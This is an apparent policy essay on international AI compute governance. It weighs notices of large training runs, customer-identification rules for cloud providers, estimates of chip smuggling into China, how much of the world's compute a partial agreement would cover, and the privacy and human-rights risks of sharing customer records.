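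A smaller first step would be for the two governments to tell each other about civilian runs above 10^26 FLOP, giving the developer's name, dates and approximate compute. This would require no foreign inspectors or customer lists. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation because they reveal less about how to build better models. The Center for American Progress argues that both countries need time for safety work to catch up with AI, and that their meetings could help create that time. Notices alone would not slow anyone down, but they would show each government whether the other was speeding up, which each now has to guess.

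### Testing the two objections

Chinese officials can cite American texts when they say customer checks serve to contain China. The January rule describes its conditions as a way to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". In April the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) called for "ending Beijing's access to U.S. and allied technology". A Chinese provider that reported its customers under rules like these would help a rival decide whom to cut off.

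That is a good description of current US export policy. Whether it would also describe a common standard depends on how the United States applied one. The first test is whether Congress requires American providers to make the same checks on American customers. The second is whether the US government approves Chinese customers who pass those checks. If it refused most of those with complete files and no military links while approving similar companies from other countries, it would be deciding by nationality. The third is whether the United States adds companies to the Entity List soon after China reports them. China could test this at little risk by reporting a few commercial customers first and waiting a year.

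The American objection is that China's reports could be false. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret, so a provider could hardly tell foreign assessors about a run that the security services wanted to hide. Wong and Fedasiuk say China's international engagement on AI may have been more for show than for substance, but they still want the United States to help write the rules.

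American officials could begin by asking for facts they already know. Nvidia should know how many H200s each licensed customer received, and intelligence agencies presumably know of some large data centres that China has never announced. Suppose that the United States knew of 15 such sites, and that China left a fifth of its large sites out of its reports at random. The chance that all 15 would still appear is

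0.8^15 ≈ 3.5%.

A complete list would therefore be fairly good evidence against careless or widespread omission, but weaker evidence against deliberate concealment, because if China were hiding sites, it would leave out the ones it thought nobody knew about. Finding those would take the inspection methods in the previous section or resident inspectors who could question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes such inspectors.

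Published models offer another check. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main training run. At the H800 chip's 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so they ran at about 35% of that peak. This is a normal rate, so the two numbers support each other. But both came from DeepSeek, because it trained V3 on its own cluster. Its count also excluded earlier research and experiments.

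## What is missed when important states stay outside

If China rejected terms like these, the United States and its allies could still apply common rules among themselves. Those rules would not cover data centres in non-participating states, customers who move their work there, or chips smuggled there. Even if every state joined, a rule about customers would not cover compute that AI companies own and use themselves.

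The table gives a rough size for each gap in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work.

| Gap | Rough size (H100-equivalents) | What a customer rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres inside a non-participating state | 2.5 million in China, without smuggled chips | Almost nothing |
| Customers who move abroad | 1 million that Chinese companies already rent outside China | Identify them if the host country joins |
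| Diverted chips | 1 million in China | Stop suspicious buyers before delivery |
| Compute that developers own | 3.3 million at three American developers | Nothing, because there is no customer |

The Chinese figures are based on estimates for 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cited in 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. IFP expects Chinese companies to have the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of the year, with about 24% of their compute rented abroad and 22% from smuggled American chips. The last row adds up Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at the end of 2025.

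### What could close each gap

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse at monitored sites, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden sites. They place customer checks under the first task. A customer check in Poland can't reveal anything about a data centre in Chengdu that no member state supervises. Members would have to rely on satellites, intelligence or their control over the chip supply.

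If Longmere moved Ternwick's order to a country outside the agreement, the Polish reseller would see only a cancelled order. Member countries could require companies in their territory to report any compute they rent, wherever it is. That would cover Ternwick, which is in Portugal, but Longmere could avoid the requirement by signing the next contract from Shanghai. The US rule on remote access would still apply to that contract if the chips were American.

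The useful time to check for chip diversion is before the sale. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough customer checks as moderately effective for screening buyers but say they can't serve as continuing monitoring. Under current US law, the original seller is generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the buyer meant to divert the chips. Still, many suspicious orders look odd from the start. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) finds that in most alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear business use for. In one case, a Bangkok company reportedly received servers that would have needed over 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

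A developer that owns its chips has to report on itself. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, were using a little less than half of the five leading American developers' combined compute. A rule that covered only rented chips would miss most of the rest.

### Shares of world compute

The share of the world that a partial group would cover depends on what is counted. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts the power capacity of all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Its figures for the end of 2026 are 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and 2 in Latin America. The United States therefore has about half of the total and China about 22%.

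Ownership of AI chips is more lopsided. Five American companies own 71% of AI compute, but Epoch AI doesn't track where those chips are, and some are in countries that might not join. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data attributing 5.5% of chips to China (1.12 million of 20.2 million). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch's database by measuring power, which gives more weight to inefficient chips.

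Neither percentage includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or chips smuggled into China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch's estimates imply a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, so Chinese companies could use roughly an eighth of the world's compute while owning much less.

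These shares are a poor guide to who trains the largest models, because most AI compute goes to other work. According to Poleg, who uses Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. Which countries join therefore matters more than how many do. The 21 countries that called for tighter control of frontier AI in September could form a group without the United States or China, but they would have hardly any frontier training to report.

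A small share of world compute can also be enough to train a frontier model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. A month-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs 100,000 H100s, which is less than a tenth of the chips in Epoch's count for China. An agreement could cover 95% of the world's compute and still miss several runs of that size.

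### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first method starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China by the end of 2025. Epoch discounts these allegations for error and scales them up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch thinks could be from 10% to 80%.

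Courts have confirmed very little of this. Epoch's table of cases cites a plea deal for only one of them, which involved 1,776 H100s.

*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report of 4 December (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), gives the newest estimate, which is higher: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, that is the power of 1.5 million H100s, near the top of Epoch's range, although it also includes chips that arrived in 2026. The report finds at least $11 billion worth of restricted chips in public trade statistics for 2026 alone, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent remotely.

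China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. This is the most striking figure but the weakest evidence of illegal trade. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so equipment that passes through Malaysia creates a gap even when the trade is legal. The category also includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence, because shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

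In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Statistics like these can reveal a route but can't identify the company that used it.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that American officials inspected in June 2025, legally rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It is unclear whether it also sent chips to China. Grunewald writes that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's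 servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Officials have established less than this. In late 2024 they found advanced chips still in boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and took this as a sign that the chips might be bound for China, according to a second article by 정, which cites the Financial Times. The Justice Department later took over the investigation from the Commerce Department. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. A listing requires no trial, and no court appears to have ruled on the smuggling allegation.

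Whether Nvidia found the missing Megaspeed chips would noticeably change the smuggling estimates. Epoch's April count of allegations included 50,000 of these chips, equivalent in computing power to about 111,000 H100s because most were newer models. That is nearly 40% of all the compute in the public cases. If Nvidia did find the chips, much of the evidence for large-scale smuggling before 2026 would disappear, though the more recent trade data would remain.

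Customer checks at Megaspeed would have identified Alibaba as a user, but they would not have revealed 50,000 missing chips, because those chips had no customer on record. Discovering that the chips were missing would have required a count of installed machines.

### Chinese companies' rentals abroad

Rented chips are easier for members to reach, but estimates of their number vary even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts Chinese rentals between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. In August 2026, the US government was still mapping which chips Chinese companies legally rented overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Common reports from providers would have supplied much of that information.

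The British company Nscale has about $3 billion of leases with ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese customers, including 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia for Tencent (Financial Times, relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026). Before the November US rule, IFP expected Chinese companies' overseas compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

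These customers can change their plans quickly. A week before that rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad while they still could. The story relied on three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

Customers may also move towards the United States. The Carnegie Endowment warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. That could help a reporting agreement, because a customer who moved from Malaysia to Virginia would come under American supervision if Congress had passed a customer-identification law.

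### A simple calculation of coverage

Suppose that members hold a share *s* of the world's usable compute, and that a fraction *m* of the training runs they want to know about can move outside. If a fraction *r* of the remaining runs use rented chips, and providers correctly identify the customer's owner in a fraction *d* of cases, then

share of runs that the rule sees = s × (1 − m) × r × d.

Take a group that includes nearly every country except China, so that *s* is 80%. Suppose that a quarter of the runs can move, half of the rest use rented chips, and providers identify the owner 90% of the time. Out of 100 large training runs in the world:

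| Step | Runs left |
|---|---|
| In member states at first | 80 |
| Still there after a quarter have moved | 60 |
| On rented chips | 30 |
| With the right owner on file | 27 |

A group with 80% of the compute would see 27% of the runs. The one-half share for rented chips matches the five American developers, and the 90% comes from the earlier example of a careful country. The one-quarter share of customers who can move is a guess, and should be lower for those who need the newest American chips. The calculation also assumes that training is spread across countries in proportion to their compute, and that customers who move can find available chips and are no more dangerous than those who stay.

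The last assumption is the least realistic. If developers badly wanted to hide ten of the 100 runs, eight of those would start in member states and would probably be among the first of the 20 to leave. The rule would still cover 27 runs, but none of these ten, which are the runs it is meant to catch.

Members can use the same formula to decide what to improve first. In the table, one or two assumptions change at a time, and developers' reports on their own chips are assumed to be as reliable as providers' files, which is optimistic.

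| Change | Runs seen out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Only 5% of runs can move, because likely host countries join | 34 |
| Every country joins | 45 |
| Developers also report runs on their own chips | 54 |
| Every country joins and developers report their own runs | 90 |

In this example, members would gain more from covering their own developers' chips than from persuading every other country to join. They could also cover those chips without negotiating with anyone.

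### Whether a partial group is worth having

A group that includes the United States could cover most frontier training if developers in member countries also reported their own runs. Members would then learn of a new model during training, months before a competitor outside the group could copy it. China is also unlikely to overtake the group soon. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at only 15 to 20% of US investment, even though Rhodium expects Chinese spending to double this year to about $139 billion.

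Access to chips could persuade more countries to join. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have announced data centres with a combined capacity of almost 24 gigawatts, by Europe 2031's count, and few of them could fill those buildings without American hardware. The reaction to the November rule suggests that this dependence is real. 정 reports that the Emirati company Damac, which had supplied Nvidia capacity to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. But this is evidence of fear of losing chips, and a country that joins out of fear may supervise its providers half-heartedly.

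Opponents argue that such pressure sends customers to rival suppliers and speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that US controls correlate with faster chip production in China. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so the correlation doesn't show how much the controls contributed. For now, the rival supply is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of advanced memory, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind through 2030.

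Rhodium's scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, which helps show what is at stake in this dispute.

| US policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through American hyperscalers | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

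Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. But if strict enforcement caused the faster growth, the fair comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which are both 5 to 1. In that case, the United States would have a larger lead for a few years (12 to 1 in 2027, in Rhodium's estimate), but that extra lead would be gone by 2030.

Both sides are arguing about a policy of denying chips. A rule that only identified customers and reported their largest runs would give an honest Chinese company much less reason to switch suppliers, as long as members didn't use the reports to deny it service. The more members use customer records to enforce export controls, the more customers will avoid the reporting system.

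### What the three-month lag says about the gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

This weakens the hope that a partial group could keep advanced abilities within its borders. If members learned of a dangerous new ability when one of their own companies released it, they might have about three months before a similar model appeared outside, which is less time than Ternwick's training run. Once that model's weights were public, anyone with enough chips could run it, and a record of who trained it would not prevent that.

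The lag is much weaker evidence that China can do without foreign compute. 정 reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to chips abroad. According to Grunewald, financing filings indicate that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes the filings. More generally, researchers have found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Some of the computing behind the three-month figure may therefore have taken place in countries that could join an agreement, where a customer-identification rule would have recorded it.

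A small gap in test scores also doesn't mean a small gap in training compute, because a developer can catch up with less compute by using published methods or distillation. The comparison leaves out unreleased models on both sides, and the models it includes came out too soon to reflect the November rule. If the lag grows during 2027, access to foreign chips probably mattered a great deal. If it stays at three months, Chinese developers have either found other chips or learned to manage with fewer.

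### Who should join first

Of the countries still outside, the most useful early members would be those where customers are likely to move, such as Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Gulf states. They have few frontier developers with secrets to protect, and many of their data centres depend on American chips. Leaving them out would encourage Longmere to rent computing power there.

China is a harder choice because the terms it would accept may be too weak for everyone else. If members dropped ownership checks to get its signature, they would miss Ternwick in Poland and get reports from Shanghai that they could only partly verify. The United States and its allies could instead keep full customer checks among themselves and begin by agreeing with China on the simple notices of large training runs described in the previous section. These notices would apply to runs on a developer's own chips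 as well as rented ones, so they would cover compute inside China that no customer rule in Poland or Malaysia could.

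## Privacy, human rights and commercial secrecy

Each additional country in an agreement would close a gap in coverage, but its government might also gain access to other members' customer records and misuse them. The danger depends mostly on whose records the agreement covers. A broad rule would include every foreign cloud customer, including journalists, activists and small firms, while a narrow one would cover perhaps a few dozen large AI developers.

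### A news site and a training run

Suppose journalists fled an authoritarian country that has since joined the agreement, and they now run a news site on a small server they rent in Poland for $20 a month. The 2024 Commerce proposal had no minimum size, so a similar rule would require the provider to record the editor's name, address and payment details, and the time and IP address of each access to the account. An IP address often shows roughly where someone is, so these records could help her former government find her.

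A threshold would remove Sorrel from the files. The table shows the smallest bill that would bring a customer under each rule, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization.

| Size that triggers a check | Smallest bill | Who would be on file |
|---|---|---|
| Any foreign account | Nothing, since free trials count | Everyone from Sorrel to Ternwick |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | AI start-ups and many companies that run finished models |
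| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | Probably a few dozen large developers, and some other heavy users |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | The largest developers |

Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to cover workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which correspond to the last two rows. Almost any newspaper or charity would fall below even the 10^24 FLOP threshold, which an agency might need to detect split training runs.

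A rule for foreign customers also affects domestic ones, because a provider has to check everyone to find out who is foreign. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American digital-rights group, pointed out that a driving licence doesn't prove US citizenship or permanent residence. An American journalist might therefore have to give a cloud company a copy of her passport to show that the rule doesn't apply to her.

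A narrow rule would avoid most of the risk that a broad rule poses to individuals. It would do much less to protect commercial secrets, because the few companies it still covered would be the ones with the most valuable secrets.

### What the Commerce Department heard in 2024

The most serious legal objection to the US Commerce Department's proposal concerned the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that protects cloud companies' customer records. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that officials need a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain a customer's name, address and payment details, so the department could not make providers send them routinely. *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes companies and rights groups, raised the same conflict. A high reporting threshold would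 not resolve it, because the Act protects large customers' records too. Congress would probably have to create an exception for training reports.

The Center for Democracy & Technology supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but called it disproportionate to keep every foreign customer's data for two years after an account closed. It warned that the stored data would attract the same hackers, and that keeping it might conflict with EU rules that often require companies to delete personal data they no longer use. The Global Network Initiative said governments would probably order providers to hand over the data.

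CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include major cloud providers, feared that other governments would copy the customer-identification rule to target dissidents, journalists and human rights workers (CCIA, 2024). It also expected providers to withdraw free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic, because they could not afford to check every user.

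The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized firms, complained that the definition of a cloud service could include blog hosting. It cited a presidential advisory committee, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might increase friction with allies. That committee includes industry executives. Its conclusion and the Chamber of Commerce's similar objection are weak evidence about customers who rent thousands of chips.

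Companies also suggested ways to narrow the proposal. Microsoft asked the department to have providers collect less customer data (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). A joint letter from trade associations, summarised by SIIA (2024), asked the department to consider the AI training reports separately from the general customer check. An agreement should separate them too, because most of the privacy objections apply to the general check.

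### Interpol's notices

Interpol, the police organisation with 196 member countries, has long experience of governments misusing a shared system. A member can ask it to circulate a red notice, which requests a person's arrest. Interpol's constitution forbids involvement in political, military, religious or racial matters, and its staff review each notice before publication.

Abusive Interpol notices still get through. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who had left China, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 because of a red notice requested by China. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month, but this made little difference because Morocco was already holding him. Hasan spent 43 months in jail, according to *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026).

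Governments have also misused Interpol data that looks harmless. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, based on leaked files, describes how Belarus reported an opposition figure's car as stolen. Police arrested her at the Albanian-Greek border in August 2024. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database.

Russia used Interpol's messaging system to ask other police forces for personal data on exiles. In one request to Germany and Armenia, Russia did not mention that the subject was a journalist. Turkey supplied detailed information about two opponents of President Putin, in one case while Russia was under special controls (Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*).

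It is unclear how common such abuse is. Grossman Young & Hammond's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* reports that only 40% of the data Interpol's appeals body examined in 2024 complied with the rules. But most of those files had been challenged, and Interpol has about 86,000 red notices in circulation. Its own reviewers found 2,462 non-compliant notices and similar requests in the same year. The share of abusive notices may therefore be small, but many of the people they name could end up in jail.

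A compute agreement would give governments similar opportunities. Sorrel's former government could send other members a refusal notice claiming that she had used forged papers, and providers in several countries might close her account before anyone checked. It could also pretend to be tracing a hidden owner and ask Polish officials for the name of whoever paid for her server. A narrow rule would prevent both, since providers would have no file on her and members would have no reason to accept a notice about a $20 server.

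### Charities and banks

Money-laundering rules have harmed customers less deliberately through de-risking, in which banks sometimes drop or restrict whole categories of customer instead of assessing each one. RUSI's *FATF's Recommendation 8* reports that British banks closed the accounts of many Muslim charities and their leaders over about a decade. In eight African countries, many banks kept blanket restrictions on non-profit groups even after national assessments had rated most of those groups low-risk, according to a study described in Just Security's *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic*.

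The FATF's standards are probably not the main reason banks drop customers. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) concluded that banks do so mainly because serving those customers isn't profitable enough, although compliance costs can contribute. The FATF has an interest in that conclusion, but the explanation is plausible and would apply to cloud companies too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on a single customer review. Sorrel pays $240 a year, so even the cheapest review would cost more than two years of its payments. The cost would be trivial for Ternwick, whose contract is worth about $175 million.

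A different risk for large customers is being refused service because of their nationality. Nvidia's sellers reportedly threatened to cut off data centres with any Chinese customers. They were avoiding a legal risk, much as banks do, and a higher threshold would not stop them. Members could limit refusals under the agreement to the shared grounds for refusal notices, such as a concealed owner, but this would conflict with US export rules.

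Governments have also used FATF standards to justify repression. RUSI says that Nicaragua gave itself new powers in 2022 to shut down groups working on human rights and democracy, under the guise of complying with the FATF. ICNL's *How AML/CFT Measures Affect Civil Society*, a study of five African jurisdictions, found that such rules restrict charities unintentionally and "at times strategically". The standards made it easier for officials to present a crackdown as an international duty, but it is hard to say how much repression they caused, because these governments could have found other excuses.

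### Trade secrets

A developer's chip records reveal roughly how large its next model is and when training should finish. A competitor could use them to time its own release or to judge how much to spend. The information is most valuable to competitors during training, which is also when an agency needs it to detect a split run.

The training reports in the 2024 proposal would also have covered past security breaches that might have exposed the customer's model, according to Allison and Triolo. Anyone who stole these reports would learn which developers were easiest to attack.

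Leaks from bodies that hold sensitive files are common enough to plan for. Disclose and the BBC used thousands of leaked internal Interpol documents. In 2020 journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked reports from banks to the US Treasury about suspicious transactions. Many of those reports recorded only a bank's suspicion, so the leak could harm customers who had done nothing wrong.

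Compute providers that sell their own AI models, such as Google and Microsoft, also pose a risk to commercial secrecy because they compete with some of their customers. They already have their customers' billing records, but a rule requiring them to ask about training methods or security would give them information about competitors that they don't need to run the service. This is another reason for developers to send those details directly to a regulator.

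### Necessity and proportionality

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows interference only if it has a clear legal basis and is necessary for a legitimate aim such as national security. Courts also ask whether the interference is proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the harm and no less intrusive measure would work.

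A broad rule would probably fail this test if its purpose were to find large training runs. The provider can already tell from Sorrel's bill that Sorrel isn't training a frontier model, without knowing the editor's name. Governments could defend identity checks on small customers as a way to stop hackers, but they would need evidence that the checks work.

A narrow rule has a much better chance. Ternwick's file would consist mostly of company information, but identifying its ultimate parent requires asking who owns it, and the founders have privacy rights. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a requirement to let the general public see registers of companies' beneficial owners, but the authorities kept their access. Members could probably share ownership records among regulators, but they should not publish them.

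Sending records abroad adds conditions. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state sharing intercepted communications must ensure the recipient has safeguards against abuse. Customer records are less intimate than intercepted messages, but a court could apply similar reasoning to them.

The closest EU precedent is a planned agreement to send airline passenger data to Canada. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the EU could not conclude it as drafted, even though Canada has strong courts. Among other things, the court wanted limits on keeping data about passengers who had left Canada without raising suspicion, independent approval for most uses of the data after passengers arrived, and restrictions on passing it to other countries. EU law also treats sending personal data to an international organisation like sending it to a foreign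 country, so a compute agency would need comparable rules.

Allison and Triolo warned that European privacy activists might cite American customer checks in another legal challenge to EU-US data transfers. Such a challenge would affect many companies that don't rent AI chips.

### The UN cybercrime convention

The cybercrime convention that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 shows how broad a data-sharing agreement can be. It lets states seek electronic evidence from one another for any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, including crimes unrelated to hacking. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that some governments impose such sentences for criticism, journalism or same-sex relationships, and that the convention leaves most privacy safeguards to national law.

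The convention has a clause against using it to suppress human rights, and another that lets a state refuse to help if it suspects political persecution. But the second clause only permits refusal, so a government that wanted good relations with Sorrel's former rulers could still send them the editor's address.

A compute agreement could avoid much of this by listing the few purposes for which members may request records. It could also forbid members from helping with a request when they have good reason to suspect persecution.

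### Which safeguards would hold

High thresholds protect individuals best, because a government can't misuse a file that no provider has created. They work even if a member has no independent courts. The agreement should also state that it requires no identity checks below the threshold, so that governments can't cite it as a reason to check everyone. In 2023 the FATF similarly clarified that charities need not meet the same standards as banks. RUSI doubted that new wording would restrain governments already determined to misuse the rules. A statement in the agreement also wouldn't stop a country from checking small customers under its own law.

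Members could limit what they share to company codes, chip types and chip-hours, and leave IP addresses and payment details with the provider. Encrypted matching would also hide most company names. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to check the documents that prove a customer's US status and then promptly destroy them. Peer reviewers would need some evidence of who owned a customer, but a provider could keep extracts from company registers and destroy copies of passports. Limiting the shared data would protect customers even where courts are weak, because the foreign government would receive so little information.

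*Purpose limits.* A promise to use records only for AI safety is a much weaker protection. American officials also need to know that Longmere owns Ternwick to enforce export controls, and under the 2024 proposal the same bureau would have handled both the records and the controls. The United States could give the records to an agency with no role in sanctions, and companies could sue if that agency passed them on. A purpose limit would give companies little protection in a country where judges follow the government's wishes.

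*Notice and appeal.* Customers need to know about an accusation before they can challenge it, but immediate notice could help a guilty customer hide evidence. Members could allow a short delay in giving notice, with a fixed maximum. Under the 2024 proposal, the department could have withdrawn a provider's exemption from the customer check without notice or appeal, which CCIA complained about.

Appeals also have to be fast. Interpol's appeals body received a record 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, according to Estlund Law's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024*. Its delays are serious, and one Russian businessman in France waited seven months for a decision. A compute appeals body would need enough staff to decide within weeks, and the customer should keep its chips in the meantime unless there is an urgent danger. This could work with members that have weak courts if appeals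 went to an international panel or a court in the provider's country, since an appeal in the accusing country would be nearly useless to Sorrel.

Independent reviewers should be able to inspect a log of every request and hear complaints from the people affected. The FATF found that most of its country evaluations had not analysed due process, even where reliable sources had widely reported abuses. In 2025 it created a procedure for handling reports that a country's rules were harming charities, but the Global NPO Coalition complained in *Key outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary impacting civil society* that neither charities nor UN human rights experts could trigger it directly. An agency that kept its own log could review requests without the requesting state's help, but it could not see what officials later did with the records.

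The country that holds the data can protect it by refusing other countries' requests, regardless of the quality of their courts. Interpol's experience suggests that this works when someone examines each request. Its staff blocked 14 Russian requests in the first four months of 2024, seven of them against judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. But Interpol later eased its controls on Russia, and it keeps most such controls secret to preserve cooperation and avoid politicisation. Members of a compute agreement should publish suspensions and set in advance how many proven abuses lead to one.

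A suspended country might stop sending its own reports in response. If China did so, the other members could lose their only official information about its largest training runs. The agreement should therefore separate the right to request customer records from the duty to announce large runs. States with weak courts could exchange only the announcements, while states with independent courts could share more detailed records among themselves.
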